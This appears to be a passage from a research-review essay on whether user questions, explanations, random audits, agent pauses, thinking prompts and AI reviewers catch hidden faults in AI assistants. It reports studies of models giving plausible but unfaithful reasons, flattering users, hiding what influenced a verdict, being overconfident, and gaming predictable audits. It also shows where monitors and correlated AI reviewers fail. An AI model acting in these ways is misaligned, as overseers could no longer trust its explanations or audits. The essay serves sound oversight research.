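The second premise, that better prediction makes departures rarer, becomes less secure over time as expectations change. A traveller who has had forty perfect bookings may complain about a seat she would once have accepted. People may also give a better assistant harder jobs, which leave more room for surprises. But these changes would mainly make people quicker to question visible faults. If C's users questioned every visible fault, they would still question only about 12 of its 120.

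Users might also learn to distrust an AI system's agreement with them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice did more to bring together the choices of people with opposite leanings among those who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. This is consistent with frequent users making more allowance for flattery, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

Some faults clearly look like what the user wanted. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs even before RLHF, although they were looking for mistakes. No study here measures how many of the faults in ordinary use are hidden in this way.

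The most serious objection is that users may ask fewer questions because there are fewer faults. This objection is consistent with all three premises, because they are true of both B and C. The premises explain why silence is weak evidence that a system is safe, but they don't show that a quiet system is dangerous. To show that, someone would have to find out what happened to its hidden faults.

### What nobody has tested

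None of these experiments tests the whole argument. Wen and colleagues trained models and had real people judge the results, but the evaluators couldn't ask for explanations. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues worked without users. Naveed and Fain recorded approval, and Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions. Nobody varied how well a system predicted its users' preferences and then counted how often those users asked it to explain itself.

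A direct test could randomly assign people booking assistants that know either a little or a lot about them. Researchers would plant the same hidden faults in both, let people ask questions, and not mention explanations. They would also need to keep the assistants equally accurate in other respects, because a system that predicts preferences better will often make fewer mistakes.

The most useful result would be how often people questioned the hidden faults. The example assumes a rate of 2% for all three assistants. If people questioned hidden faults less often when the assistant knew its user well, C would be even worse than the table suggests, and B would lose some of its advantage over A.

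## When people do ask, does the answer help them catch mistakes?

Asking an AI system to explain itself protects a user only if the answer helps her tell a wrong output from a right one. In most experiments on this, researchers show people an explanation without waiting for them to ask, so the results measure how useful the explanation is rather than how useful it is to ask.

In a small study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions each. They then answered the same questions again, this time challenging it with follow-ups, such as asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 second attempts, they gave the same answer as before. In the other three they corrected a wrong answer, but in two of those ChatGPT had simply got the question right the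 second time.

Their confidence changed more often than their answers did, rising in 19 cases and falling in 8. Only about 11 of the original answers were wrong, so there was little to correct. The study is too small to show that asking doesn't help, but it does show that people can become more confident after asking questions without becoming more accurate.

### Judging exam answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who mostly couldn't check the AI's answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

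The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. Another also saw the full *reasoning trace*, the text the model wrote while working on the problem, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the big AI companies show their users. The last two groups saw an explanation that a different model wrote after the answer. One group's explanation gave only arguments for the answer, and the other's gave arguments for and against it.

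| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | n/a |
| Full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| Later explanation, in favour | 58.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| Later explanation, for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 72.4% |

"Helpful" here meant that the explanation helped the person understand how the AI had reached its answer. People rated the trace lowest, and it was the only text the model had produced while solving the problem. They gave the highest rating to a one-sided argument from another model that had no part in solving the problem. That argument also led them to accept the most wrong answers.

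Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted far more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with two-sided explanations and higher than the 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

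But the column on wrong answers matters most for oversight, and the trace made no difference there. The two-sided explanation did best, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the eleven-point gap between the best and worst conditions could be chance. The main text gives no significance tests. Two-sided arguments may also confuse people who don't need them. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80.0% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 61.5% of the time when they saw arguments on both sides. These subgroups are small, however.

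People judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. They accepted 35.6% of those answers and judged 66.7% correctly, compared with 86.7% accepted and 55.8% judged correctly when they rated the trace helpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a clue that the answer was wrong. A company that chose explanations by how helpful users found them would tend to remove that clue.

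### Six job applicants

People in the exam study had little to compare the answers with. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) gave people the evidence they needed to spot a mistake. In their online experiment, 218 people, about 40% of whom had some recruiting experience, rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an AI system's suitability score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low.

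Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One applicant was fluent in English and had an above-average grade, but the chart showed both lowering the score. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong.

On a five-point scale, participants found the inaccurate scores more unexpected than the accurate ones (3.36 against 2.74) and trusted the system less (2.53 against 2.97). Their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by an average of 27 points, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. In the statistical analysis, violated expectations accounted for the whole drop in trust but only part of the change in ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues measured expectations rather than varying them, so the evidence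 that violated expectations caused these changes is weaker than the evidence that the inaccurate scores did.

The researchers had predicted that the charts would make inaccurate scores seem more unexpected, but they did not. People who saw the charts felt they understood the system better (3.04 versus 2.58), but their ratings stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than the ratings of people who saw no charts. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference.

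This last result came from an exploratory analysis, and all the errors were large and in the same direction. Still, it is troubling for anyone who hopes explanations will expose hidden faults, because the charts contained evidence of the mistake. We can't tell from the experiment whether people failed to compare the charts with the CVs or compared them and found the charts convincing. Spillner's participants often spent less than five seconds on an AI's advice, which makes the first possibility easy to believe.

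People can catch a mistake if they notice that the system's explanation is odd. *The Impact of an Explanation-Induced Expectation Violation in Explainable AI* (De Zoeten, 2024) found that people trusted a system less when its explanation violated their expectations. Lower trust would help if the explanation was surprising because the output was wrong, but a correct output can also have a surprising explanation.

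### Plausible and faithful explanations

The charts in the hiring experiment were at least consistent with the scores beside them, but an AI system can also give a reason that had little effect on its output.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Jingyi Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it coherent and understandable, *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its output, and *useful* if it helps people with their task, such as deciding whether to rely on the model. It can have any of these qualities without the others.

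Suppose the traveller's assistant says it booked the afternoon flight to avoid her nine o'clock appointment. The explanation is faithful if the calendar entry changed the booking. If the assistant took the first flight on a list and would have booked it anyway, the explanation is just as plausible but unfaithful. In that case, deleting the calendar entry wouldn't change the booking, and she couldn't tell that from the explanation.

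One way to find out is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with prompts taken mostly from real conversations. In one case, a user had asked for a short story about two shows chosen from a list of 14. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model, Qwen3-8B, chose it in all 30 attempts, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show having been "a big hit". When the researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only four.

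The show was just as famous at the bottom of the list, so its fame can't explain the drop. Nobody reading the model's reasoning would have suspected that position mattered, because the stated reason is sensible. This does no harm in a request for a story, but a recruiter who asked why an AI had shortlisted a candidate would want to know if it was because the candidate's file came first.

### How often models give the real reason

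Most measurements use planted hints. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and pick out the cases where it changes the model's answer. They count how often the model mentions the hint in those cases. In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. That range is too wide for one figure to represent AI models in general. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In related work, Young classified the same answers using three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

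Young also found, using a keyword search, that the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore usually miss an influence that appeared in the model's reasoning. Recent models also solve more problems without any visible reasoning, which leaves less to inspect.

Karvonen and colleagues came closest to testing a real explanation request by asking two models why they had given particular answers. In some cases, a user had described a personal dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong, and that opinion had changed the model's verdict. When asked to explain the verdict, the smaller model mentioned the user's opinion in about 1% of these cases, and the larger one never did. When other kinds of hints had changed their answers to factual questions, the models mentioned the hint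 9% and 38% of the time, respectively.

People who suspect a system of flattering them may not find out by asking it to explain itself. The system may have agreed with them because they gave their opinion, then offer some other reason when they ask. Developers who train models on users' approval may also be rewarding explanations people like to hear.

Training a model to report such influences helps only if it learns to report them when they actually occurred. After training on the results of similar experiments, the larger model cited the user's opinion in 61% of the cases where that opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 31% of the cases where it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to explain the same verdicts from the transcripts, cited the user's opinion every time. This was correct in half of the cases, but it couldn't help a reader tell which verdicts the opinion had changed.

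*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a 2026 paper, found that models' explanations of their decisions helped other models predict what the first models would do in similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from the explanations of models without special training. They suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, since the earlier research used decisions based on structured data and theirs used strange behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. If so, explanations may be more faithful for routine decisions than for the odd ones that people most want to ask about.

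Faithfulness may also depend on how much the model needs its written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model couldn't do the task without it. In other research, models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

A visible error in the reasoning doesn't prove the answer is wrong. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model solved school-level maths problems whose steps a computer could check exactly. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. A user who rejected every answer with flawed reasoning would have rejected these correct answers too.

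### What helps people reject wrong answers

An explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, because someone checking a fact needs evidence about the fact and may not need to know how the model arrived at it. In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, each with an answer from a fictitious AI. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could also write a follow-up question, but they got no reply.

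| What came with a wrong answer | People who accepted it | People who wanted to ask a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 76.9% | 25.6% |

The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so these acceptance rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to. Showing an explanation alongside the sources removed most of the sources' benefit.

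Sources also helped people direct their questions at wrong answers. Without an explanation or sources, people were slightly more likely to want to question a right answer (71.4%) than a wrong one. With sources but no explanation, they wanted to question 47.1% of the wrong answers and 34.4% of the right ones.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link. When the AI was wrong, even people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect how careful they already were.

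Self-contradictory explanations did help people catch mistakes. In one answer, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and appeared in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

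In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people the AI's moral judgment of a situation shown in a picture, along with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| What was wrong with the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
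| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

People were good at spotting things that shouldn't have been there but much worse at noticing what was missing. Missing steps were also the most common error in the reasoning of the six models that Park and colleagues examined. The traveller would face the same difficulty with her unchangeable ticket. If she asked why the assistant had chosen it, the assistant could truthfully reply that the flight was direct, left at her usual time and cost the least, without mentioning that she couldn't change the ticket.

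Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. People who agreed with the AI's verdict also tended to report fewer errors, although some may have disagreed because they noticed an error. This matters for hidden faults because a user who likes an output already agrees with it.

Evidence seems most useful when people doubt an explanation. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found that people looked at the underlying evidence less often when the AI gave an explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) similarly relied on web searches and their own knowledge to spot errors in a model's reasoning, and they found long traces overwhelming.

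Better displays can make long traces easier to follow. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, when they saw it as an interactive diagram instead of raw text. The paper doesn't claim that this reasoning matches what the model actually did, so a clearer display may just make an unfaithful account easier to understand.

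### Counting questions as checks

A company might treat every question from a user as evidence that somebody has checked the output. Suppose that users question 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and that they respond to the explanations as people did to the one-sided arguments about exam answers. They would reject 42 of the wrong outputs and 234 of the 900 correct ones. The company would record 1,000 checks, but users would have accepted 58 of the 100 wrong outputs, and about 85% of the outputs they rejected would have been correct.

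Those rates come from hard problems and an AI that was wrong half the time. People using a more reliable system might reject fewer right answers, but would probably also catch fewer wrong ones. Users who can check an answer themselves should do much better.

A company that judged its oversight only by how many questions people ask could mistake an improvement for a decline. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people most often wanted to question wrong answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources. Adding either one reduced their questions, but explanations led them to accept more wrong answers, while sources led them to accept fewer.

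Researchers would learn more by recording what users did after they got an answer, such as whether they corrected the output or left it alone. But they could tell whether users chose correctly only if they already knew which outputs were wrong.

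## Can oversight work without waiting for users to be surprised?

A company can look for wrong outputs without waiting for users to doubt them. It can examine actions at random, have the system request a check, make users think before they accept a result, give them better evidence, or have someone other than the user ask the questions.

Each method needs to find hidden faults even when the user is content. That requires a check that starts without a complaint and a checker who can recognise the fault. The ticket that the traveller can't change is a good test case because she is pleased with it.

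### Auditing at random

In the earlier example, users asked 24 questions per 1,000 actions for both Assistant B and Assistant C, although B had 20 hidden faults and C had 110. Suppose the company picks 50 of each assistant's 1,000 actions at random and examines them closely. On average, B's sample will contain one hidden fault (50 × 20/1,000) and C's will contain 5.5 (50 × 110/1,000). User satisfaction doesn't affect these averages.

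Samples vary, so a single audit can mislead. B's sample will contain three or more hidden faults about 7% of the time, and C's will contain fewer than three about 7% of the time. A company that set its warning level at three hidden faults would therefore judge either assistant correctly in roughly 93% of audits.

All this assumes the auditor recognises every hidden fault she examines. An auditor who recognised only 18% of them would report about one fault from C, as many as a perfect auditor would report from B. The company could plant faults to measure how many its auditors miss.

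An auditor who saw only the traveller's confirmation would probably be as satisfied as the traveller. She would have to look up the ticket's conditions and the price of a flexible one, and she might still not know that the traveller's plans were uncertain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. Reviewers may also disagree about what they see. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

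Auditing 50 actions would take between four and ten hours at the rates found in two studies. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports that, for a study of web agents, two researchers took about 20 hours in total to label the steps that mattered in 96 runs, or about 12 minutes a run. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people each spent around 15 minutes working out what had gone wrong in three failed runs, or about five minutes a run. Neither group was doing an audit, though, and it helped the six people to know that every run had failed.

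A 5% audit would also find only five or six of C's 110 hidden faults, and the other users would still have the wrong ticket. The audit is more useful if it reveals a cause. If auditors see that the assistant always buys the cheapest fare, its developers can change that rule for everyone.

Random sampling is worst at finding a single disastrous action, which an audit of 5% of actions has a 95% chance of missing. A company could audit a larger share of high-stakes actions, but it should still choose them at random. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent games its audits, predictable ones are no better than none, because the agent can behave well when it expects a check and misbehave the rest of the time.

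### Checks that the system starts

Most audits happen after an agent has acted, when money may already be gone. An agent could instead pause during a task and ask its user to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should do this.

They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each, including planning a trip and editing an image. People usually went through the same sequence:

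- **Confirming:** they compared the final result with what they had wanted.
- **Diagnosing:** if it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
- **Correcting:** they told the agent how to fix it.
- **Redoing:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

People missed an error in five of the 40 trials. Two of these involved a hotel that cost slightly more than necessary but had better transport links, so it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake.

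The researchers then built a model that schedules pauses to minimize the total time. Each pause takes some of the user's time, but with too few pauses, an early mistake spoils everything after it, leaving more to search through and redo.

Suppose the user has approved everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next pause after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the result at step *j*;
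- the chance that every step since *i* was right, multiplied by the expected time to finish from *j*;
- for each step *m* that might contain the first mistake, the chance that it does, multiplied by the time to diagnose the steps up to *m*, correct *m*, redo steps *m* to *j*, and finish the task from there.

The model works backwards from the last step to find the best next pause from each point. In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time, the third 90% and each of the last two 85%, and confirming, diagnosing or redoing a step always takes the same time. A user who has just approved the first step should check again after the second, third and fifth.

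To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's pauses, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the pauses. The pauses shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by only about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

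The simulated agents got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, depending on the task, which implies they would complete a whole task without a mistake only about a third of the time. Six of every seven trials contained an error. With a better agent, the pauses would save less time and the model would schedule fewer of them.

The model bases these pauses on how often the agent fails, so they can reach a user who suspects nothing. For example, participants expected shopping to need few checks, although agents often get it wrong. But the model assumes that people recognise a mistake when they look at it. If the traveller approves her unchangeable ticket at a pause, the model treats every step up to that point as correct. Any later search for errors starts after that pause, so a hidden fault that gets through becomes harder to find.

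### Warnings before something goes wrong

A system can also warn its user about a particular problem. For *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a screw into a gearbox kit. Each participant saw three failures with different kinds of messages. One message said only that the robot could not complete its task. Another, given after the failure, named the action that had failed. The third was given before the failure, when the robot detected a problem that would make it fail, and described that problem.

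The table shows how many people then identified the cause correctly.

| Cause of the failure | No explanation | Explained after failing | Explained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24.2% | 37.7% | 63.5% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59.4% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| The kit was out of reach | 33.3% | 38.7% | 81.3% |

People also trusted the robot most when it explained problems in advance, and 127 of the 186 preferred those explanations. Timing may not be the reason, because the early explanations also contained better information. A less informative explanation, such as "I was not able to detect the screw", leaves it unclear whether the bin was empty or the camera was blocked.

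The robot could warn early because its programmers had listed its assumptions, such as that the kit was within reach, and had added a check for each by hand. A booking assistant could similarly check whether a ticket allows changes. It would warn the traveller even if she was pleased with the booking, but only if a designer had thought of ticket conditions beforehand.

Liu and colleagues' system, ReUseIt, writes its own checks. It runs a web task several times, finds the steps where the agent got stuck, and adds conditions to test before or after those steps. If a condition isn't met, the agent tries again up to three times before it alerts the user and explains what failed. Across fifteen kinds of task, the success rate rose from 24.2% to 70.1%. However, the system creates checks only from runs where the agent recorded some difficulty, so a run in which the agent bought the wrong kind of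 ticket without recording any difficulty would not produce a check.

An agent could also ask for help whenever it is unsure, but this works only if it is unsure at the right times. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 were more confident than their success rates justified on all five benchmarks, with all three methods tested. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar problem when a model estimates whether an agent built on the same model will succeed. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer models may estimate their chances of success more accurately.

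In all these designs, the system determines what reaches the user. An assistant that ignores ticket conditions when booking is unlikely to mention them when it looks for problems to report.

### Making people think first

A pause achieves little if the user clicks straight through it, so some designs make people think before they can accept an AI's advice. Researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and required pauses before a diagnosis.

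In an influential early experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to press a button, commit to their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before they could see them.

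| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the correct answers that people lost by seeing bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind of design (57% and 56%). This suggests that those who had to think first also rejected some good advice.

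The experiment found no clear difference in how well the button and the other two forcing designs worked. Unlike the "why" button beside a finished booking, this button hid the advice as well as the explanation. People had to start thinking about the meal without knowing the AI's suggestion, whereas the traveller already has a flight she likes.

People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The overall difference in how much people wanted to use the two kinds of design was not statistically significant, but it was significant among those who enjoy demanding thinking, who also gained the most from the forcing designs.

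Later results have been mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the approaches with positive effects, but finds that many other attempts to improve people's reliance on AI had no effect or made it worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) forced people to pause only when their trust in the AI was high. Participants then relied less on the AI when it was wrong, and their decisions became more accurate. This approach is promising for hidden faults because it prompts contented users to check the AI, provided the system can identify them.

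Thinking prompts have had less clear results with AI agents' plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgment, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at one of its steps, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step changed, a third had to answer both questions, and a fourth only had to click "Proceed".

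According to the paper's summary, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most. It did reduce it more than the what-if question, which people considered more helpful. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no prompt differed significantly from clicking "Proceed".

A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks even found that the question about assumptions made accurate feedback less likely, with an odds ratio of 0.45. It also reversed which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. If so, the result would support the question about assumptions.

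The meal experiment also shows that thinking prompts depend on what people already know. Nearly half of the people working without AI could find the right ingredient, so making people think gave them a chance to use their knowledge. A traveller who has never heard of ticket conditions could think about her booking for 30 seconds and still approve it. If she sees the same prompt on every booking, she may also start answering it out of habit, as users of Claude Code seem to do with permission prompts.

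### Evidence that is easier to inspect

Zhang and colleagues tried to make checking quicker instead. In their 96 runs, web agents took an average of 12 steps, but only about three mattered for checking the answer. Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages the agent relied on. It then reopens them as the agent left them, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts.

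In one case, the user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in nearby Highland Park. The answer alone, an address and a price, gave little sign of this. HANSEL highlighted the wrong location at the top of the page, where the user could change it and see the correct results.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary display with source links for another four. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

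| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

With HANSEL, people worked faster and found the task easier, but the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people gave 19 correct answers out of 28 with HANSEL, compared with 17 without it. Their confidence rose much more clearly. Some of that confidence was misplaced, since they still missed about a third of the wrong answers with HANSEL. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right.

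The participants had agreed to check the answers, and a researcher was present while they did, so the experiment can't show whether a satisfied user would open the evidence. She might be more willing to look if checking took a minute less, but she would still have to start the check herself.

HANSEL can reveal some omissions. When one agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from its existing knowledge, HANSEL had no supporting page to show, and an empty display might make a user suspicious. But HANSEL can't show a page that the agent should have visited but didn't, such as the fare conditions if the traveller's assistant never opened them. It also missed about 14% of the pages the two researchers had marked as relevant.

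### Somebody else to ask

The traveller is satisfied with her booking, but a trained reviewer could still question it. The reviewer could ask the same questions about every booking, such as whether the customer can change the ticket and what a flexible one would have cost. The reviewer wouldn't need to find the booking odd, or rely on the customer to use any legal right she has to an explanation.

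Human reviewers are too slow and expensive to question every action, so companies increasingly use AI systems instead. AI systems don't get tired, and Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its tester experiment. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and a second AI system may miss a hidden fault for the same reason the first one did.

There is a good deal of evidence that AI models share blind spots:

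- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.
- *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised AI judge with general language models, and the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

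The second finding is the most awkward for oversight because AI reviewers may become less independent of the systems they review as assistants improve and their remaining faults become harder for people to spot.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), suggests that these ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models from five families and found that mixing families reduced the correlation between errors "but not the blind spot".

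An AI reviewer could also raise too many alarms. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and another that refers five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has a worse outcome, because human attention runs out.

People can find out how good an AI reviewer is by checking a random sample of its verdicts. Liu and colleagues did this with the model that judged whether their web agents had succeeded. A person checked 45 of its verdicts and agreed with 35. The published rates imply that 16 of the 45 runs had failed and that the AI judge had passed four of those 16.

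### One ticket, five checks

No experiment has compared these methods on the same hidden faults. The traveller's ticket at least shows where each might fail.

| Method | Does it start while she is content? | What it needs to catch the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Yes, if her booking is in the sample | An auditor who looks up the conditions |
| Pause or warning from the assistant | Yes, if the assistant raises the matter | A check that covers ticket conditions |
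| Prompt to think first | Yes | A traveller who knows that conditions vary |
| Clearer evidence | Only if she chooses to look | The conditions among the pages shown |
| Outside reviewer | Yes | A reviewer without the same blind spot |

Clearer evidence does worst on this test because it still depends on the user being surprised, although it would make an auditor's work quicker. Prompts to think reach users who aren't surprised, but give them no new information. Warnings could protect every customer at little cost per booking, but only against faults that someone has foreseen or that the agent has already encountered.

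Random audits and outside reviewers depend least on the traveller or the assistant, and they work better together. Suppose an AI reviewer examines all 1,000 of Assistant C's actions, catches 80 of the 110 hidden faults and passes the other 920 actions. A random audit of 50 of those 920 would find, on average, about 1.6 of the 30 remaining faults. If the reviewer had caught only 10 faults, the audit would find about five. The company could then see that its reviewer was missing many faults, as long as its human auditors didn't miss the same ones.
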